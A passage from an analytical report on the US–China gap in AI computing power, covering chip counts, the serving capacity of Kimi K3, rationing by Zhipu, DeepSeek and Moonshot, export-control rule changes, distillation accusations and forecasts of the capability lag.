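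OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. No comparable figure exists for China as a whole. If Chinese companies used three quarters of their chips to serve users, the gap in research compute would be much larger than the gap in total compute. If they turned users away, the research gap would be smaller. The type of chip also matters. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of its serving compute, because H20s did much of the serving.

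Chip counts also overstate usable computing power if some chips run below their rated speed or stand idle, as a smuggled server may after a fault without Nvidia's technical support. Cloud companies could resolve part of the uncertainty, since they know who rents their chips. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

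## Company records: can Chinese developers serve their models at scale?

Between January and August 2026, the Chinese developers Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot each restricted access to their models or raised prices. Their notices are evidence of how many users these companies can serve, which can't be determined from chip totals alone. A developer can earn a high benchmark score with one running copy of a model, but a popular service may need thousands.

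### The chips for one copy of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would take up 20 H200s.

Moonshot cut this requirement by almost half. It trained K3 to work with 4-bit parameters in the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) measured the published files at 1,561 gigabytes, a little more than 4 bits per parameter, partly because the format also stores scaling factors. Files this size fit on 12 H200s, but in practice an operator uses 16, because servers usually hold eight chips and each chip needs some memory for computation. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used serving program, lists two servers of eight H200s as a verified arrangement.

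Running a copy of the model takes more chips when each chip has less memory. Hyperstack ran one copy on 32 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so 17 could barely hold the parameters, and an operator would probably need three servers, or 24 chips. For chips with more memory, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of eight Nvidia B300s, which the model "can barely fit", or 16 B200s.

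K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it consists of many small networks and uses only a few at a time. For each token it activates 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion parameters in all. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because all 896 experts must stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

### From one copy to a million agents

The number of users that one copy of a model can serve depends on its throughput, the total number of tokens it generates per second across all users. One user posted results from a test on 16 H200s to Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A single request ran at 16.8 tokens per second. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens per second, and half of the requests took a minute or longer.

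On 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, vLLM reached 118 tokens per second for a single user, seven times the H200 figure. It reached 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and K3 checks them in one pass. The two tests used different software, which explains part of the difference. But H200s also lack circuits for K3's 4-bit format and must convert the parameters before calculating with them. The 4-bit format, which Moonshot uses to save memory, therefore works best on a generation of chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

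The H200 test gives a pessimistic estimate of a commercial service's throughput, because its author used a day-old set-up and throughput was still rising at 54 requests. The chips' arithmetic speed gives an optimistic estimate. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, that chips achieve about 10% of their rated speed when they generate tokens. At that rate, 16 H200s would produce about 7,600 tokens per second.

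Prices suggest that the true figure is in between. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour to rent, and Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A host that charged Moonshot's price and earned nothing from input would have to generate about 1,200 tokens per second to cover the rent. The calculation below assumes a middle value of 1,000 tokens per second for a copy on 16 H200s.

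The service needs 16 × *u* × *v* / *q* chips, where *u* is the number of users or agents active at once, *v* is the average tokens per second each one needs, and *q* is the tokens per second each copy of the model delivers. The table gives the number of H200s needed for two loads.

| Load | *q* = 147 | *q* = 1,000 | *q* = 7,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at once, 10 tokens per second each | 109,000 | 16,000 | 2,100 |
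| 1 million agents at once, 20 tokens per second each | 2.2 million | 320,000 | 42,000 |

On the middle assumption, a million agents would need 320,000 H200s, about a sixth of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. The estimates differ fiftyfold across the columns, so engineering matters as much as the number of chips. The calculation excludes the computing power needed to process users' prompts and any spare capacity for busy hours.

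Agents may need more chips than the table suggests, because they work with long contexts. A model keeps a cache of data on all the text it has processed, and this cache shares memory with the parameters. In the H200 test, the cache could hold about 309,000 tokens, enough for three agents with 100,000 tokens each. K3's design limits the problem, since 69 of its 93 layers store a fixed amount of data however long the text gets. Operators can also spread the experts over more chips, which frees memory on each chip but makes every user more dependent on the network between them. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for production, according to GMI Cloud, which rents out chips.

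### Why token totals are hard to compare

A company's daily token total is an imprecise measure of how much it serves. On the middle assumption, 100,000 H200s running K3 would generate about 540 billion tokens a day, but a published total may also include the tokens that users send in, many of which the service has already processed and only looks up. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for such cached input to K3, a fiftieth of its price for output. Two companies could therefore report the same total while one did many times as much work as the other.

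A token from a small model that classifies messages also takes far less computing than one from K3, and models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. An American company's token total and a Chinese company's would be comparable only if both companies separated new input, cached input and output, and gave the active parameters of each model. Chinese services that run on rented chips abroad would complicate the comparison further, because their tokens are weak evidence of the supply of chips in China.

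### Rationing at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Zhipu was the first of the three to ration. A surge of users after it launched GLM-4.7 left it short of computing resources. *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*, in The Edge Singapore, reports that from 23 January it cut daily new subscriptions to its coding assistant to 20% of their existing level. According to the financial site Longport, Zhipu released each day's new subscriptions at 10 a.m., did not limit renewals and gave no end date. Three weeks later it raised the price for new subscribers by at least 30%. *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) gives the rapid increase in users as Zhipu's reason.

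On 30 July Zhipu announced that its coding plan would move to credits. It said the purpose was to make usage "clearer and easier to predict" (*Plan Update Announcement*, 2026), so the change is weak evidence of a shortage.

Of the three companies, DeepSeek has said most clearly that a particular kind of hardware limited what it could sell. When it launched V4 in April, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Geo News (2026) reports. It expected the Pro price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were available in quantity in the second half of the year.

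In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent. By the start of July, it planned to double prices at busy hours and leave the others unchanged, according to The Next Web (2026). On 13 August it announced much larger increases, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). V4 Pro's output price rose from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. Flash's rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times. DeepSeek said its aim was "to allocate resources more reasonably".

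For V4 Pro, most of this increase reversed the discount. The price before the 75% cut works out at $3.48, so the new peak price is about 14% above it and the off-peak price is 43% below it. By contrast, even Flash's off-peak price more than doubled.

The difference between peak and off-peak prices is better evidence of a shortage than the price increase itself. A company that runs out of chips every afternoon and has idle ones at midnight gains by moving work to the quiet hours, while one that only wanted more revenue would have little reason to halve its prices at night. DeepSeek (2026) advertises the lower rate for "more flexible workload scheduling". It also limits each account to 500 simultaneous requests for V4 Pro and 2,500 for Flash, according to the reseller APIYI (2026), so a customer who wanted to run several thousand agents on V4 Pro would hit the limit immediately. APIYI thinks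 DeepSeek raised prices because of this congestion rather than unit costs.

Evidence of outright failures at DeepSeek is weaker. The Asia Society describes "a steady drumbeat of service degradation events" and attributes them to overloaded chips, but it doesn't say how many there were, how long they lasted or how many users they affected. Faulty software updates and network problems also cause outages, so a list of incidents would be weak evidence of overloaded chips unless it included the causes.

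Moonshot ran short of GPUs within days of launching Kimi K3 in July. It paused new subscriptions with a notice that read, "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). Many users had already found K3 slower than the leading American models. The Chinese version of the notice, reproduced in 千龙网's *Kimi致歉* (2026), applies the pause to consumers. It adds that Moonshot would put all its existing computing power into serving current subscribers, and that later subscribers would buy the coding tool separately from the main service so that the company could match capacity to use. Moonshot probably meant all the chips it already used for serving. If it meant every chip it had, serving customers was also taking chips from its researchers.

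The evidence on Alibaba is indirect. Some large Chinese cloud providers raised their prices in spring 2026 as computing costs rose, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. Alibaba has far more money than the start-ups, but it has to divide its chips between its Qwen models and its cloud customers.

### What a sign-up cap can show

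Each of these measures followed a popular release, and a company with plenty of chips might have needed them too. *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge. But Su thought the main reason was probably that Moonshot had failed to foresee how popular K3 would be. Developers do not keep enough spare hardware for their busiest week, because they would have to pay for it the rest of the year.

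Lack of money is another possible cause. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that export controls and limited capital both hold back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Money was probably not Zhipu's immediate problem, since it had completed its stock-market listing in the month of the cap. Moonshot had raised more than $2 billion in May, two months before its pause.

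The two causes are hard to separate. If the controls make chips scarcer and more expensive in China, a company's budget buys fewer of them, and the company will experience this as a lack of money. DeepSeek's price increase may also have had financial reasons. The company was raising funds and preparing to list its shares, and Rai notes that its founder would have to balance investors' expectations against the cost of new infrastructure.

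American companies also faced a shortage. Yicai Global reports that Amazon and Microsoft were among the providers raising prices, in some cases by as much as 463%, and that the price of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in half a year. DeepSeek was cutting its price at the same time, which suggests that its price is a poor gauge of its chip supply.

The notices also omit the total number of sign-ups, so Zhipu's 20% can't be converted into a number of users. A company that turns people away may still serve more users than a rival that accepts everyone. The notices do show that capacity limited sales at Zhipu and Moonshot for at least part of the year. DeepSeek was more specific in its April statement, naming high-end compute as the constraint and expecting a Chinese chip to ease it. It would not have needed that relief if it could have bought Nvidia's newest hardware freely,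 though it might still have had to wait for the hardware.

### Low prices and efficient designs

Yet Chinese models are cheap. Even at peak hours, V4 Pro's output costs less than a twelfth of the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an estimate by a cofounder of a company that tracks business use of AI that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost.

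A low price indicates a low cost per token or a willingness to accept a small profit, but it does not indicate a large supply. Moonshot's prices were on its website throughout the pause, when new customers could not subscribe.

The prices reflect real efficiency gains, which let Chinese developers serve more users with the chips they have. Besides using mixtures of experts, they have made attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the rest, more efficient. DeepSeek's compressed version of attention cuts the cache by more than 90%, according to Somala, so each chip can handle more users at once. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says Chinese laboratories' methods make the attention calculation about ten times simpler.

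In the months after DeepSeek released R1, Somala concluded from this that Chinese developers could run twice as much inference as the United States if they had 15 times less hardware but served models 30 times as efficiently. The efficiency figure rests on an estimate that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. That estimate appears to be a ratio of list prices, which include profit, and o1 was expensive. The conclusion also assumes that American developers would not adopt the same methods, although DeepSeek had published them.

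By 2026 the advantage was much smaller, at least for the strongest model. K3 cost $0.95 per task on one widely used index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.47 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Moonshot had used some of its efficiency gains to build a bigger model. Users get those gains as better answers, and a given stock of chips may not be able to serve any more people.

Somala's point that older chips are at less of a disadvantage in serving than in training has held up better. By Somala's estimate, a chip one generation old gives 60% to 70% of the current generation's performance, and Huawei's Ascend 910C could reach 60% of an H100's with careful tuning. China also had many small, disconnected clusters left over from a rush to build models in 2023. They were little use for a large training run, but each could serve a small open model. They are less suited to K3,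 which needs at least 16 or so closely linked chips.

DeepSeek prepared V4 for Chinese hardware from the start. Kumar and Sahu (2026), in *From Chips to LLMs*, report that it can run on Huawei and Cambricon chips and that eight Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to it on the day of release. They still see too few chips, inefficient clusters and slow links between chips as obstacles to wide use in China. They write that in a large model, chips can spend up to half their time communicating, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles capacity.

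### Foreign hosts and American chips

When a developer is short of computing capacity, open weights let other companies serve its model. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after it paused subscriptions. Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were offering the model that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens. The launch software supported Nvidia's and AMD's current chips. Customers outside China could therefore use K3 at full speed without relying on chips in China.

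For such customers, the route offsets the shortage almost completely. Moonshot's researchers may benefit too, because every user who goes to another host frees capacity at Moonshot. Few customers can take this route alone, however. Renting Hyperstack's 32 H100s around the clock to run a single copy would cost about $560,000 a year, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure.

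Companies that hosted earlier open models typically kept the revenue, and Moonshot AI wrote K3's licence to recover some of it. Under the published terms, any company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". The newsletter Interconnected calls the first threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms and was seeking them with large American ones.

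The developer and the host therefore share the income, on undisclosed terms. Most users are the host's customers. The host holds their accounts, sees what they ask and learns where the model fails, and it can offer them an American model alongside K3. According to Heim, a developer short of chips loses users, and with them income and data. Licensing fees replace some of that income but little of the data.

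Foreign hosting also doesn't give the developer or the Chinese government any chips to use for other work. A host in Virginia will answer customers' questions with K3, but it won't run Moonshot's experiments unless Moonshot rents the machines, in which case the controls on remote access may apply. Chinese hosts such as Chinasoft, which has a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, draw on the same limited national chip supply as the developers, so users inside China gain much less from open weights than users abroad.

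## What happened when the rules changed: separating export controls from other causes

The shortages at Zhipu and Moonshot could have come from the export controls, a lack of money or a bad forecast of demand. The causes of the capability and compute lags are similarly uncertain. To attribute either lag to the controls, an analyst has to estimate how large it would have been if Chinese companies could buy chips freely, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is to examine what happened after the US government changed the rules. If a change mattered, chip supplies or model quality should have moved afterwards by more than other events of those months can explain.

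The first rule is the least useful for separating the effect of export controls from other causes. BIS issued it in October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American companies then began to spend far more on chips, so their compute would probably have pulled further ahead of China's in 2023 under any trade policy.

### The H800 gap and DeepSeek V3

Nvidia sold A800s and H800s to Chinese customers until BIS extended its export controls to cover them in October 2023. Based on the chip counts given earlier, these chips added about 155,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

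The effect on models took much longer to appear. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after BIS closed the gap in its rules. A comparison of Chinese models just before and just after October 2023 would have found no effect. Over the longer period, the frontier capability lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and then shrank, even though the rules were stricter than before.

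V3 also probably did not need the gap. DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million, a figure Osmonbekov repeats. At the company's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. The 116,000 H800s in China provide about that many in a day.

DeepSeek could also have trained V3 entirely on its 10,000 older A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H800's speed with 16-bit numbers, and about a sixth with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The same run would have occupied all 10,000 A100s for about five to eleven weeks, leaving researchers few chips for anything else. The gap therefore mainly gave the company more compute for experiments.

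### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

The H20 ban lasted from April to July 2025. Sales stopped at once, but the lost computing power was small because an H20 does so little arithmetic. Even at 100,000 chips a month, a three-month stop would have removed 45,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of the compute in China at the end of that year. Memory bandwidth matters more for serving users, and by that measure the same chips equal about 360,000 H100s, so any harm from the ban was to serving capacity.

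There is no visible effect on the best models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and it matched GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But three months is too short to measure an effect reliably. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, so weak sales after that could reflect Beijing's policy as much as Washington's.

The H200 licences of early 2026 should have been a better test, because they loosened controls on a chip suited to every use, but only about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for another shipment of about 600,000 to enter from Hong Kong. Beijing had reportedly urged some companies earlier to pause their purchases and buy domestic chips instead, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry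 Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

A delivery that adds 2% to the national stock can hardly change the compute volume lag, but it could make a difference to a single model. At 40% of their rated speed, 40,000 H200s would perform 10^26 operations, four times the estimate for Kimi K3, in about ten weeks. But the licences seem to have contributed little to K3. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises The Information's report *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to that report, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and this access played a vital role in training K3.

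### First effects of the November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of access, and companies and lenders reacted within days. The table separates what had happened by late November from what companies or people close to them expected. It draws on Kok and colleagues, Parekh, ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

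| Who | Reaction | Status in late November | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Paused work on a US$480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance | Happened | Kok and colleagues |
| At least two of Nvidia's server partners | Suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia | Happened | Kok and colleagues |
| Moonshot | Scrapped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Happened | Parekh |
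| Tencent | Slower development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model | Expected | Kok and colleagues |
| Alibaba | A lower long-term target for data centre expansion | Possible | Kok and colleagues |
| Moonshot | 12 months or more between major models, up from six | Expected if it loses all overseas compute | The Business Times |
| Z.ai | Release of GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Possible | The Business Times |

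The events in the table so far have affected only money or future deliveries. They have not taken any running chips away from Chinese companies, because data centres with large Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. For scale, the US$480 million loan would buy 9,600 chips if an eight-chip server costs US$400,000. If these are B200s, they equal about 22,000 H100s, or about 2% of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad.

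The warnings about models are weaker evidence. ABC News reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that everyone would have less advanced compute to work with, however early they had begun to lease or build capacity abroad. Lau knows Tencent's plans, but he also has a reason to blame the US government for a late model. Alibaba was still assessing the consequences. Its capital spending had risen 60% to $7.6 billion in the quarter before the rule, so a lower spending target would be a clear change of direction.

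The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 also fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. The newspaper also reports that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A fall of this size would be expected if Chinese tenants left the market, but the comparison starts two weeks before the rule, so some of the fall may have come before it.

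Chinese companies cannot easily replace the rented chips with domestic ones. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. The new rule was only nine days old, so it cannot have caused these waits. They reflect older limits on Chinese production, including the controls on chipmaking equipment, and they will increase the new rule's effect on Chinese companies.

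The effect on volume could be large. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, IFP expected total rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, twice the compute of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

But too much changed that autumn for a simple before-and-after comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences against copying in September. Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, which the new rule did not require. The company reinstated him six days later. A slowdown in 2027 could come from any of these changes.

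Comparing companies will help identify the cause more than comparing dates. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres in China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. If the rule is slowing Chinese developers, the start-ups should fall behind the large companies. If the defences against copying are responsible, companies with their own data centres should suffer about as much as the start-ups.

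### Money and Beijing as causes of the volume lag

China would have less compute than the United States even without export controls, because its companies have less money to spend on it. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost twelve to one. That is wider than the seven-to-one ratio in compute, so the difference in investment would explain the whole compute gap if private investment were the only source of money. It leaves out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits, where the gap can be smaller. Alibaba's spending in its latest quarter works out to about $30 billion a year, more than a third of the $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025.

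The controls also reduced how much compute Chinese buyers got for their money. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $80,000 each. If an H100 costs $30,000, the same money would have bought 600,000 of them. The extra 380,000 would have raised the compute in China at the end of 2025 from 1.9 million to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and lowered the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 7.6 to 6.3.

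This is a minimum estimate, because it holds spending constant and covers a single product. With cheaper chips and no fear of another ban, Chinese companies would surely have ordered more. They already pay smugglers' prices and rent computing capacity in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if money were the only limit. The paused loan also shows how the two causes mix. ByteDance's supplier lost its financing because of a rule on chips, but this will look like a shortage of capital in its accounts. Chan is therefore right to name both causes, but nobody has a reliable way to divide the lag between them.

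Beijing's restrictions are easier to quantify, at least for 2026. In the earlier calculation, the American stock reaches 31 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year and China's reaches 3.3 million, a ratio of 9.4. If Beijing had admitted the 600,000 H200s, China would have 3.9 million and the ratio would be 7.9, which would erase almost all of the year's increase. For most of 2026, Beijing refused more compute than the United States allowed Nvidia to deliver.

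Whether to count this as an effect of the controls depends on why Beijing did it. A government that trusted its supplier would have less reason to force companies onto slower domestic chips. After the H20 ban and its reversal, Chinese officials could expect Washington to cut off any chip their companies came to depend on. Tan Kong Yam, an economist quoted by Kok and colleagues, concludes that China cannot rely on the goodwill of individual American executives. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and might have protected it anyway.

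Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that the controls slow the expansion of AI in China but have not stopped its development, according to a summary by Observatorio Global. The chip figures support the claim that expansion has slowed. China's continued development needs an explanation, since it has kept its best models within several months of the leader's with a seventh of the compute.

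### Distillation

American officials explain the short capability lag mainly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of prompts, such as programming tasks, and records the answers. It throws away the answers that fail a check, for instance by running the code. It then adjusts its own model to make the remaining answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises

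−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the recorded answer and *p* is the probability that the developer's own model gives to that token. The method saves compute because the developer doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning.

The accusations became more detailed during 2026. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

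On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which American models each had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that distillation had let DeepSeek understate the cost of V3 at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology, Osmonbekov reports.

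Counts of accounts and exchanges are good evidence that companies collected the data, but they don't measure how much the resulting models improved. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the three companies together collected 32 billion tokens. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. Distilled answers on this scale cannot replace the main body of training data or the compute needed to process it. They could make a large difference in the last stages of training, when a developer uses a much smaller amount of carefully chosen material to teach a model to reason or use software tools.

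The September crackdown is a partial test. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers told The Information that the newest American models carry a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The delay came too early for the chip rule to have caused it, but the same person thought the rule could delay the model further.

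Other releases from that autumn suggest the opposite. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and the model came close to the best American models on one index. Z.ai itself released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times as large. Either company may have gathered its data before September, so these releases don't prove that distillation is unimportant.

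Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on an earlier Z.ai model, argues that the model's progress is "really not a distillation story". GLM-5.3 had about 750 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3, yet it beat K3 on many benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. A model that outscores the one it was supposedly distilled from on a test must have learned something from another source. However, these were mostly coding tests, and a developer can generate its own coding problems and check the answers automatically.

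Published methods and good researchers are the other sources. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai describe much of their work openly and can build on each other's designs, which may be why they are so close to one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 comparable to DeepSeek's V4 on most public benchmarks. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls and competes with these companies, concedes that China's labs have "world-class talent" and argues that only compute limits them. It attributes their closeness to loopholes in the controls and to distillation.

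All of these advantages would exist without export controls. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips would still read its rivals' papers and be tempted to copy answers that cost a few dollars per million tokens. Amazon's similar lag with Ergo suggests that a capable follower might be around six months behind even without a chip shortage, although a single American example is weak evidence. The controls may have added a month or two to China's lag, but the evidence so far can be explained without that effect.

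### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

Some analysts go further and suggest that the controls helped to shorten the capability lag. Burke, who credits Chinese laboratories with a much more efficient attention calculation, told Osmonbekov that they found it "because they had less compute to work with", while American laboratories at first just used more chips. The mechanism is plausible, because when chips become expensive, a company gains more from an engineer who cuts its chip use by 10%.

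The history of these methods doesn't fit the claim very well. Google researchers described mixture-of-experts layers for language models in 2017, when they had no shortage of chips. The French company Mistral released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. Mistral faced no export controls, but it had far less money than OpenAI. A small budget can evidently encourage the same efficiency measures as export controls, and most Chinese start-ups would have had small budgets even without the controls.

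Smuggled chips and distillation may also explain some of the apparent efficiency. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek did not name the chips it used in its V4 report, as it had in its V3 report. Just Security argues that distillation contributed to the efficiency gains along with engineering. A developer that distills from a stronger model makes its own methods look cheaper than they are if it leaves out that model's training costs.

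Even if scarcity made developers more inventive, it helped them on balance only if the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss of compute. If the controls multiply a company's compute by *f* and the resulting pressure multiplies the efficiency of its methods by *g*, then *f* × *g* must be greater than 1. The money that China spent on H20s bought 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000, so *f* was about 0.37. To make up for that, scarcity alone would have had to make training methods 2.7 times as efficient. At the usual pace, with the required compute halving every eight months, that is nearly a year of progress on top of what would have happened anyway.

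A lead of that size should be easy to see in 2026, but Kimi K3 costs nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead is hard to see partly because American developers can read the Chinese papers and adopt what works, so *g* soon rises for both sides while *f* applies only to one. The companies' behaviour is also evidence, since Lau did not tell Tencent's investors to expect better algorithms from the November rule.

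The narrower claim, that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on, is probably true. DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which it would be very unlikely to have done if it could buy Nvidia's best. Better evidence may come in the next year. If scarcity drives efficiency, then once Chinese developers lose access to rented chips, the compute they need for a given score should start to fall faster than the compute American developers need.

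### The forecast of a nine-month lag

In late November 2026 several outlets reported that the capability lag might grow to nine months, and some combined two separate forecasts by tying that figure to the new chip rule. CNBC reported on 29 November that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with the efforts against distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, summarises that report without giving a number of months. Ahmed had already used the nine-month figure in a headline two days earlier.

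The number comes from DeepSeek. According to Parekh's account of the report in The Information, the company's researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the gap could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies shut off distillation completely. The estimate predates the November rule, depends on a condition unrelated to chips, and has no date attached, so it is not a forecast of what export controls will do by 2027.

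The researchers were in a good position to judge how much DeepSeek relies on American outputs, but the internal estimate is weak evidence because it reached the public through two intermediaries and its reasoning is unknown. Chinese commentators outside the company agree on the direction. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive, but he expected China to keep pace in cheap, practical models.

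A chip shortage could also add several months to the lag by making releases less frequent, which raises the average on Epoch AI's day-by-day measure. If a developer's models are always five months behind on release day and come out every six months, its average lag is eight months. If they come out every 12 months, as Moonshot fears, the average is 11 months. Releases by other Chinese developers would fill some of the longer gap, unless those developers slowed down too.

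Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. While Nvidia was still selling the H20, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote that China's gap with the United States "would at least stay, if not expand", in a note quoted by Quartz. The British AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag for open models has since fallen by two to three months. But Tang Jie of Zhipu warned, according to eWeek, that the true gap might be widening because American companies hold back many of their models.

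A fair test of the new forecast needs a measure fixed in advance. CAISI already put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in April 2026, so nine months on its scale would be almost no change. Under Epoch AI's stricter rule, open models lagged by an average of six months in early 2026, the top of the DeepSeek researchers' starting range. If the best Chinese models lag by an average of six months or less under the same rule in the second half of 2027, the forecast of a wider gap will have failed. An average near nine months would confirm it. The DeepSeek version also applies only if distillation has stopped, so a short lag would not count against it if American companies were still reporting large distillation campaigns.

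A longer lag could also have a cause other than the chip rule. Developers such as Amazon and Mistral can buy Nvidia's newest chips, so if they fall three months further behind too, the more likely cause is faster progress at the American frontier. The rule would be the best explanation if the lag grew only in China, and most at the start-ups that had rented their chips abroad.

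## Studies of AI research: does total computing power set the pace of automated progress?

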